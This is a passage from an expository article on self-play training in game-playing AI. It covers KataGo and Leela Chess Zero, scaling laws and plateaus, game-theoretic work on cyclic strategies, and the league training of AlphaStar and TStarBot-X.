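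According to the KataGo project's own history, a later run that began in December 2019 passed the 19-day version in 12 to 14 days and was more than 700 Elo points stronger after about five months. Volunteers then continued training from where that run had stopped, through KataGo's training site, and this public run was still going in 2026.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that KataGo's training had grown from 513 GPU-days to over 15,000 by 2022.

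In April 2026 the KataGo project began generating games with a large new network that outside contributors had trained. In July it released its first transformers, the type of network behind language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. KataGo was still improving nearly nine years after AlphaGo Zero, but part of the gain came from new network designs.

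In chess, an engine trained by self-play took the lead and later lost it. Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, won only one of 28 games in its first season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2018. It beat Stockfish in the final in 2019 and again in 2020. Later that year, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its fast conventional search, and Stockfish has won every final between the two since. In one 2025 final, Leela won 18 games, lost 35 and drew 47, and in 2026 it finished third. By June 2025, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself. Its developers now train most of its networks on stored games from earlier self-play runs.

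### Why the curve flattens

A program may still have more to learn when its Elo curve flattens. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, explains that Elo tends to grow with the logarithm of the amount of learning, the search time or the size of the network. If a program gains 500 points between day 1 and day 10, it will need until day 100 to gain the next 500. Plotted against days, this looks like a plateau, even though each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points.

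In some games, researchers can check whether a plateau is perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly up to that size. Each run started with random play, improved, and then levelled off. Each tenfold increase in computing raised the best achievable strength by about 500 Elo points, without sudden jumps, until it reached perfect play. Below perfect play, a player with twice as much training as its opponent won about two thirds of the games.

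Reaching perfect play in Hex on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computing needed by about seven. If that factor held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would take the same card nearly 100,000 years. Jones tested no boards close to that size, and Go is a different game, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how far away perfect Go could be.

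A run can also level off because its network is too small. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row, until they stopped improving. Larger networks levelled off at a higher strength. Strength grew in proportion to the number of parameters (adjustable weights) raised to the power 0.88, so a network would score about 65% against an opponent half its size. In Connect Four, this pattern held until the networks came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly. The weakest network levelled off almost 1,200 points below that program. More training would have done little for the weakest or the strongest networks, but only the strongest had levelled off because they were close to perfect play.

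Neumann and Gros found that, for a fixed computing budget, a fairly large network works best if its training stops well before its strength levels off. With the best network size for each budget, playing strength grew as computing to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing. This is less than half of Jones's figure for Hex, and they could not explain the difference.

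Neumann and Gros extend their results to DeepMind's programs and suggest that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have had networks up to a hundred times too small for the computing used to train them. They see the long, nearly flat ends of the training curves as a possible sign of this. The estimate is tentative because Go, chess and shogi are much larger games than the ones they studied, and DeepMind used a different type of network. KataGo's gains from larger networks and new designs are consistent with the estimate.

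Nobody has a perfect player for full-sized Go, so there is no direct way to check whether a network plays it perfectly. The 9×9 board, which has less than a quarter as many points, provides indirect evidence. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes a network trained for months only on 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had significantly misjudged. The main networks have to handle many board sizes, but their errors on such a small board make it very unlikely that they have levelled off at perfect play on the full-sized board.

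*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and Oware, a board game about capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play cannot explain the peak in Oware, because networks trained with different settings became stronger still.

They traced the problem to positions near the end of the game. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so the same nearly empty boards come up often in training. The larger Oware networks became better at judging these positions and worse at judging openings. The improvement didn't make up for the decline, because a search can solve most endgames without much help from the network. The largest network's judgement of early positions improved at first, then deteriorated late in training.

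Silver and colleagues did not see this kind of forgetting in Go, where games usually end with many stones on the board and the final positions vary enormously. Neumann and Gros suspect that large networks forget openings because the estimated values of early positions keep shifting as play improves, while those of endgames stay fixed. Removing the late turns from the training data did not stop the forgetting, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

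## Why self-play can go in circles: the theory of 2017 to 2020

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself and showed no sign of going in circles. Its training method does not explain this, because a learner that only tries to beat its latest self will cycle forever in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. Between 2017 and 2020 researchers, most of them at DeepMind, studied which games cause cycling and which choices of opponents prevent it. They started from fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951.

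### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors, and both start with rock. One always plays the best response to its own latest move. The other uses fictitious play, so it plays the best response to all its past moves taken together. If two options do equally well against that history, it switches to the one it did not play last. A win is worth one point.

| Round | Answers its latest self | Answers its whole history | History so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of that history |
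|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | rock | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | paper | rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |

Before round 3, the history is one rock and one paper, the same pair as in the hall-of-fame example, so the learner plays paper again. After round 3, paper and scissors would each come out one point ahead against the history, and the learner switches to scissors. By round 8, it has played rock and scissors 37.5% of the time each and paper 25%. An opponent who knew those proportions could win only an eighth of a point per game, and this figure keeps shrinking in later rounds.

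The learner in the second column also plays each option about a third of the time, but only because the game is symmetric. Suppose rock earns two points instead of one for beating scissors. The equilibrium is then to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to each single move is still the same, so this learner rotates as before, and always playing rock would win a third of a point per game against its average play. Fictitious play does adjust to the new payoffs, because its average approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951.

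Only the learner's average play settles down, while its individual moves keep rotating among rock, paper and scissors. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that once the rotation gets going, it continues in a fixed order, whatever the rule for ties. If the learner in the table stayed with its current option in a tie, its runs would last 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds and keep getting longer. After 136 rounds, its exploitability would be about 0.07, ten times as high as with the switching rule.

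A program that uses fictitious play therefore has to keep its old policies, or train a network to imitate their average. Johannes Heinrich and colleagues took this approach in fictitious self-play, which *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes as an adaptation of Brown's method to games with many successive moves. (More recent methods for the board game Stratego instead damp the rotation itself.)

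Robinson's proof also does not rule out extremely slow convergence. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a game of ten options per player, in which halving the error takes eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that this factor has no upper limit. It is 16 in their game with 20 options and 256 in their game with 76. They designed these games to converge slowly, and ordinary games may converge much faster, but we can infer little about a training run of practical length from a guarantee of eventual convergence.

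### Policy-space response oracles

Rock-paper-scissors has three options, whereas a game like poker has far too many complete strategies to list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by treating each trained policy as a single option in a much smaller game. They call the method policy-space response oracles, an "oracle" being any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. It starts with one random policy per player and repeats four steps:

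1. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture, meaning a probability of using each policy.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture, which stay fixed while it learns.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and return to step 1.

Several older methods differ only in step 2. Basic self-play puts all the weight on the latest policy, and fictitious play weights all past policies equally. The "double oracle" method, from 2003, takes its weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table.

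In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock. The best response is paper, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table is to play only paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that, so the method stops with the exact answer, but only after finding every option in the game. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this can also happen in larger games, where listing every option would be infeasible.

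The table also gets large quickly. With 100 policies per player, it has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at the same time and estimates the mixtures during training, without storing the whole table.

They tested this version on laser tag, in which two agents with a limited view move around a small map and score by hitting each other with light beams. On one map, agents trained together with ordinary reinforcement learning scored a combined 30.4 points. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the total fell to 20.0, a loss of 34%. On another map the loss was 72%. The new method reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. The ordinary agents had learned to play against one particular partner, and training against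 a mixture of opponents largely corrected this.

The results on Leduc poker, the toy version of poker, were less clear. Policy-space response oracles at first became hard to exploit faster than neural fictitious self-play, a version of Heinrich's method that uses neural networks, but then levelled off and ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because fictitious self-play learns an average for each situation in the game, while their method picks one complete policy at the start of a game and keeps to it. But the policies from their method won more against a set of fixed opponents, probably because they had trained to exploit particular weaknesses.

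Researchers were still extending the loop in 2026. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, has a large language model generate the policies.

### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Lanctot's loop leaves open which mixture to train against, and the answer depends on how cyclic the game is. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 how to separate the two parts. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be agent $v$'s average winning margin over agent $w$, which is negative if $v$ loses. Give each agent a rating $f(v)$ equal to its average margin over the whole population. Then

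$$\phi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w)$$

The difference in ratings is the transitive part, and the remainder, $c$, is the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B by 7 points, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. If we count each player as drawing against itself, A's average margin is $(0+7-1)/3=2$, B's is 0 and C's is −2.

| Match | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
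| B against C | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C against A | 1 | −4 | 5 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors worth 5 points. In this cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out, so no agent is better than another on average. Any symmetric two-player zero-sum game can be split this way, because subtracting the ratings always leaves each agent with an average of zero. But the ratings depend on which agents are in the population, so the split does too.

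"Transitive" also has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the margins have to add up. If A beat B by 5, B beat C by 5 and A beat C by only 1, there would be no cycle, since A would beat both of the others. But the ratings would still be 2, 0 and −2, and the formula would give a cyclic part of 3 points.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the same assumption can make Elo rank players wrongly even without a cycle. Suppose the best player wins 55% of games against each of two others, and the second-best beats the third 95% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, the best player wins 110 and the second-best wins 140, so Elo ranks the second-best first. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one, which can represent such cases correctly.

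To show what happens when the transitive part is missing altogether, Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, with coordinates $(v_1,v_2)$ measured from the centre, and

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$$

An agent beats every agent up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent up to half a turn clockwise. The margin is largest at a quarter turn. If the current agent is at 12 o'clock on the rim, the best response is at 3 o'clock. The next best responses are at 6 o'clock and 9 o'clock, and after four rounds the learner is back at 12. It has beaten its previous version by the largest possible margin every time, but its average margin over all the agents on the disc has stayed at zero.

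### Growing a diverse population

If no single agent is best, training needs a different goal. Balduzzi and colleagues propose improving the population as a whole. To compare two populations, each side chooses the best mixture of its own members, and the mixtures play each other. A population with rock and paper beats one with only rock by one point per game, and a population with all three moves beats rock and paper by a third of a point. Adding an agent can never make a population worse by this measure, because the mixture can leave it out. A population can therefore make lasting progress even in a game where individual agents only go in circles.

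Training against the population's Nash equilibrium can find useful new agents, but it can stop too early. In the disc game, any three agents that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle around the centre have an equilibrium mixture equivalent to the centre point. The centre draws with everyone, so no response beats it and training stops, even if all three agents are close to the centre. Agents nearer the rim would win by more against a predictable opponent.

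To keep the population growing, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium only against the agents it already beats or draws with, a method they call the rectified Nash response. Training agents to fix their weaknesses would make them more alike and shrink the population. Rock trained to do better against paper becomes more like scissors, and paper trained to do better against scissors becomes more like rock. Training rock to beat scissors by a wider margin preserves the differences between agents.

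This training increases what they call effective diversity:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max\big(\phi(w_i,w_j),0\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is agent $i$'s weight in the equilibrium. For rock, paper and scissors the weights are a third each and there are three winning pairs, so $d=3\times\tfrac19=\tfrac13$. If one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight and $d$ is zero. Agents that merely lose in unusual ways get no weight, so they don't add to the measured diversity.

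One of the two test games was Colonel Blotto. In the version tested, each player secretly divides 10 coins between three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins that area, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). The other game, differentiable Lotto, is a smoother variant of Blotto. In both games, the rectified method produced stronger populations than the alternatives for the same amount of training, and self-play did worst.

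Self-play did worse partly because the researchers counted only its final agent. When they kept all the agents it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and ordinary Nash training in Blotto, though it still came last in Lotto. Much of the benefit in Blotto may therefore come simply from keeping old agents. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the rectified method could fill a population with specialists that are each good at exploiting one opponent. They chose Blotto and Lotto because both games are highly cyclic, so the results don't show how much deliberate diversity helps in games like chess or Go.

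### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the games people like to play share a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents the skill of a strategy, and the width at each height shows how many strategies form cycles there. The middle is wide because it contains many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Few styles survive near the top, so skill decides most games there. The shape also narrows at the very bottom, because losing to everybody takes deliberate effort.

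They proved the part about the middle. They call a game "$n$-bit communicative" if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. For any table of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down), they proved that such a game contains strategies whose results against each other match the table.

The proof constructs the strategies directly. Each strategy has a number, which it spells out in its opening moves. Once both players know who they are facing, they look up their pair in the table of winners and losers, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. If the table lists the results as one long cycle, the strategies beat each other in that cycle.

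In rock-paper-scissors a single move decides the game, so players can't send any information. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board into halves with 180 points each. Each player puts stones only on its own half, and the order in which it fills the points encodes the number of its strategy. The two numbers determine who loses, and that player resigns. There are $180!$ possible orders, or about 1,094 bits, which they round down to 1,000. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with 302 digits. Similarly, ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 allows at least 36,000 bits, since a player can make 60 tiny, harmless movements a second.

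Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the Go strategies in these cycles are weak and that a human is unlikely to use them. The theorem proves that the cycles exist, but not that a learner trying to win would come across them.

If a learner got caught in such a cycle, testing it against old opponents might not reveal the problem. In the cycle that Czarnecki and colleagues construct, each strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that the last loses to the first. A program moving up the numbers would keep beating all its earlier versions without getting any better at Go. Its poor play would show only against opponents from outside the cycle.

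### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved a link between cycles and population size for an idealised game made of layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get wider up to some point and then narrower. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current ones.

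A population at least as large as the widest layer is guaranteed to reach the top. If one of its members is already above the widest layer, the population only has to be as large as the layer its strongest member occupies. Each new strategy has to beat every current member, so it can't come from a layer below the strongest member's. New strategies can't keep coming from that member's layer either, because once the population contains the whole layer, no strategy in it can beat every member.

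If the population has only one member, a layer of rock, paper and scissors can trap training forever. If it has all three, the next strategy must come from a higher layer to beat them all. Two members would also be enough here, because no option in the layer beats both rock and paper. The proposition therefore gives a sufficient population size, but not necessarily the smallest.

For Go, the safe population size is too large to be useful. All the strategies in a cycle must be in the same layer, so if Go had this structure, one of its layers would contain at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. A population starting below that layer would need to be just as large to be safe. Since AlphaGo Zero succeeded without a population that large, it must have avoided most of those strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a well-chosen network design or imitation of human games can start a learner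 higher up the spinning top, where the layers are narrower. This explanation is plausible but not part of the proof.

### Looking for the shape in real games

Real games don't divide neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues measure something similar from tables of results. They compute the Nash equilibrium of all the strategies in the table, group those with positive weight, then remove this group and repeat with the rest. The size of each group, or "Nash cluster", indicates how much cycling there is at that level.

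They applied this to nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and the maze game Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs searched and including some that tried to lose. In all nine games, the clusters were small at low and high skill and largest in between. In Blotto they kept growing with skill, because a strong player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, seemed to behave like Blotto, so the hypothesis may not fit every game people play.

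In a simulated training experiment on the same tables, the researchers repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got caught in cycles, but those above a certain size, which varied by game, reached the best strategies in almost every case. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough to reach the best strategies in the disc game.

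These tests support the hypothesis only for the strategies they sampled. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies, and programs that search for good moves are not typical of them. The StarCraft data came from 900 agents from AlphaStar's training, most of which had trained to beat earlier agents. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that these data show the shape of AlphaStar's population, and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

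In one calculation for tic-tac-toe, they avoided sampling by applying the theorem to all strategies that look a given number of moves ahead. The length of the cycles it guarantees fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. The theorem gives only a minimum length, so longer cycles could still exist among skilled players, but this calculation is the most direct link between the proof and the narrowing at the top.

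Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They drew on more than a billion games from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, sampling 120,000 games for each month of Lichess data. They divided players into narrow bands by Elo rating, treated each band as one strategy, and built tables of how each band scored against every other. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. In simulated training on these tables, populations of 50 or more reached the top.

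Most players' ratings also fall between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players may get stuck there because they face so many styles that can counter their own. The data can't establish this, and the method may exaggerate the pattern. A rating band isn't really a strategy, because it contains many people with different styles. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's predicted result, and these predictions never form cycles. Such gaps are most likely at the very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so some of the narrowing at both ends could come from missing data.

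Researchers have to observe a training run to learn whether it goes in cycles. The Go and Hex runs described earlier improved steadily with self-play alone. Bertrand and colleagues note that others have seen cyclic behaviour in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, though for many players the results still fit a simple ranking. In StarCraft II, DeepMind found that agents trained by plain self-play tended to lose the ability to beat older strategies, so it also trained AlphaStar against past versions and agents that looked for its weaknesses.

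## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: training against many opponents, 2019

In 2019, two systems that had learned largely by playing against themselves beat professionals at video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II and trained in a league, a population of current and past agents that play one another. Some agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, and 80% of its training games were against the latest version of itself.

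### Why StarCraft II is hard for self-play

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building.

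Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and the agent finds out only at the end whether it has won. AlphaStar also had no tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used to find a better move to imitate in every position.

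DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, compares StarCraft II to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. Some armies beat others in a cycle, and players often have to commit to an army before they know what the opponent has chosen.

A learner can also give up on a good strategy too early. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Building aircraft and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. As the agent's play narrows, it also forgets how to beat strategies it no longer meets. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019) reports that even fictitious self-play, which trains against a mixture of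 all past versions, did not produce strong agents.

### Three roles in the league

DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Every agent in the league started as a copy of one of these networks and then learned from games against other members. The training program periodically saved a copy of an agent. These copies, called players, no longer learned but stayed in the league as opponents.

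| Role | Agents | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | The latest main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents, or earlier versions of them | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
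| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to end up with, have to beat every player in the league. A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, so its strategy can be useless against anyone else. For example, a surprise attack in the first few minutes may fail against any player who expects it. But if it works against a main agent, a frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league, and the main agent keeps playing against that copy until it learns a defence. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Resetting the exploiters makes them start a new search from human play instead of refining their last strategy.

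DeepMind compares exploiters to a practice partner who exposes a friend's flaws to help them improve. The league resembles the policy-space response oracles of Lanctot and colleagues, which repeatedly train a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones. The main difference is that each role in the league has its own kind of target.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

Playing all past players equally often wastes games, because a strong agent beats most of them almost every time. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play instead, which picks past players according to how much trouble they cause. If the agent beats player $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

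$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents. The usual weighting is $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, the agent's loss rate raised to some power. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative is $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Suppose there are three past players and $p$ is 2.

| Agent's win rate | Squared loss rate | Share of games | $x(1-x)$ | Share of games |
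|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

With squared loss rates, the hardest opponent gets about 71% of the games. If the agent then raises its win rate against that opponent from 0.2 to 0.6, the opponent's share drops to 38%, and the evenly matched opponent becomes the most frequent, at 60%.

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose an agent beats 899 players 95% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against one exploiter. Under uniform sampling, it would meet that exploiter once in 900 games and could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. If opponents are sampled in proportion to the agent's squared loss rate against them, the exploiter gets about a quarter of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximising the agent's worst result, whereas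 ordinary fictitious self-play maximises its average.

An agent also learns little from opponents so strong that it always loses. Main exploiters therefore use the $x(1-x)$ weighting to choose among earlier versions of the main agents, which they play half the time and when they win less than 20% of their games. Struggling main agents use this weighting too. The same expression gives the strength of the learning signal under Elo.

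### The 44-day run

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Each of the 12 learning agents used 32 of Google's specialised processors and played 16,000 matches at a time.

DeepMind then entered the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. The agents had to move a camera around the map as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Their final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster level, the top league, and were rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The networks trained only to imitate human players averaged 3,699, which was above 84% of players.

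To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with Protoss agents on one map. The main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 when they trained only with one another and their past versions. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in Elite opponent scores 603. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against similar ones.

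Another set of experiments left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents chose opponents. An even mix of self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play scored 1,540, self-play alone 1,519, prioritised fictitious self-play alone 1,273, and uniform fictitious self-play 1,143. Uniform fictitious self-play has a proof of eventual convergence, but it did worst in a run of limited length, probably because it spent so many games on opponents it already beat.

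Self-play agents were nearly as strong against the test opponents as agents trained with the mixed method, but they were more prone to forgetting how to beat their own past versions. To measure this, the researchers found the past version that each version of an agent did worst against, then averaged those win rates over training. The average was 46% for self-play agents and between 69% and 71% for agents trained by the other three methods.

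### What happened without human games

An agent that learned only by competition, without any human games, scored 149 Elo, below the 418 scored by the game's built-in Very Easy opponent.

Imitation alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network scored only 1,020. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation network's choices raised the score to 1,400. The last 140 points came from giving the agent a summary of the strategy in a human game, including the first 20 buildings and units, and rewarding it for following a similar one. The agents therefore had to be kept close to human play throughout training, not only at the start, because competition otherwise led them to drop strategies before they had learned to use them well.

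This is a problem for the claim that competition alone drives discovery. A copy of the learner is always an evenly matched opponent, but that helps only if the learner sometimes stumbles on better play. In backgammon the dice produced variety, and in Go the search found better moves. In StarCraft II an untrained agent rarely builds a working army by chance, and its opponent is just as weak, so neither learns much from the other. DeepMind concluded in October that, without some prior knowledge, even a diverse league would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

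The experiment does not fully establish that conclusion, because it stopped after 10 billion steps, a little over two days at the speed of the full run. A much longer run without human games might have got further. Competition also improved AlphaStar a great deal after it had learned from human games, taking it from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%. Starting from human strategies, it found new ways to play. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its strategies and style were "entirely its own". In the January version, some agents built more workers than their bases normally hold, and others sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy.

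### Was AlphaStar going in circles?

Vinyals and colleagues give several reasons to think the main agents were not cycling through old strategies. The agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races. At various points in training, the researchers also computed the Nash equilibrium of all the players saved so far, which is the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit. Most of the weight in this mixture went to recent players. One player created on day 20, for example, was part of the mixture for only five days before newer ones made it obsolete. If old strategies had kept returning, old players should have regained weight.

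The researchers also counted three-way cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million involved an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. StarCraft II therefore has many cycles that learning agents can reach, and the main agents mostly avoided them. This is stronger evidence than the theorem of Czarnecki and colleagues, because the cycles in that theorem may contain only strategies that no sensible player would use.

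All of these tests compare league members with one another, so they won't detect a blind spot that every member shares. As an outside check, the researchers trained agents to follow 17 human strategies and kept those agents out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on. The main exploiters did worse against the main agents over time, which Vinyals and colleagues read as another sign of robustness. It could also mean that the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses.

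### Weaknesses that people found

AlphaStar earned its Battle.net ratings against opponents who did not know whom they were playing and had no chance to practise against it. The ratings therefore do not show how well it would hold up against someone who had studied it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure" how exploitable it is under repeated play.

Earlier matches had the same limitation. In December 2018 a preliminary version beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual race. The machine-learning researcher Irpan notes in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that DeepMind used a different agent in each game, so neither player could learn the habits of one opponent. MaNa then beat a prototype that had to control the game camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with units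 carried in by transport, and the prototype wasted time moving its army back and forth. In October 2019 MaNa said he could still spot some weaknesses in the improved system.

DeepMind published the recordings of AlphaStar's Battle.net games, and other researchers found failures in them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) reports that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies, and attributes this to poor scouting. One such strategy was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun towers near the enemy base early in the game. This kind of attack had been popular early in the January league before agents learned to beat it, and it was one of the 17 strategies in DeepMind's outside check. AlphaStar improved on average against those 17 strategies, but the final agent was still vulnerable to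 people who used the cannon rush well.

In another game, a human opponent left one worker hidden on AlphaStar's side of the map. AlphaStar ignored it and lost to an attack by workers and defensive buildings. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes this game and also reports that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built the same four kinds of unit in all its games against other Zerg players.

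### TStarBot-X and ROA-Star

Han and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale. They used 288 graphics processors and trained only for matches between two Zerg players on one map. The original league processed data about 50 times as fast, though it also covered three races and four maps.

A faithful copy of the league, with one main agent and two exploiters of each type, lost most of its variety within five days. Nearly all its agents came to rely on the same five kinds of unit. An earlier attempt with a different network ran for 20 days and had a similar result.

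Resetting the exploiters caused the trouble. AlphaStar's exploiters could start again from imitation and catch up with the main agents in a day or two. The same number of steps would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware. Tencent's exploiters trained for shorter periods, so they were too weak to threaten a main agent that never reset, and they fell further behind as it improved. League training therefore depends on exploiters learning much faster than the agents they target.

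In TStarBot-X, the system that Han and colleagues built instead, some exploiters started from one of six networks, each trained on human games with a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from earlier exploiters that had done well against the main agent. The team also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the agent to follow them. After 33 days, the league was much more varied. Over the last nine days of that run, the main agent won nine of ten games against two players ranked in the Master league, one below Grandmaster.

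The main agent also learned a bad habit from the league. For a time, it built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its own base, even before seeing any aircraft. It had learned to do this because a strong exploiter was walling off its base and then attacking from the air. Training too much against an exploiter can fix one weakness and create another.

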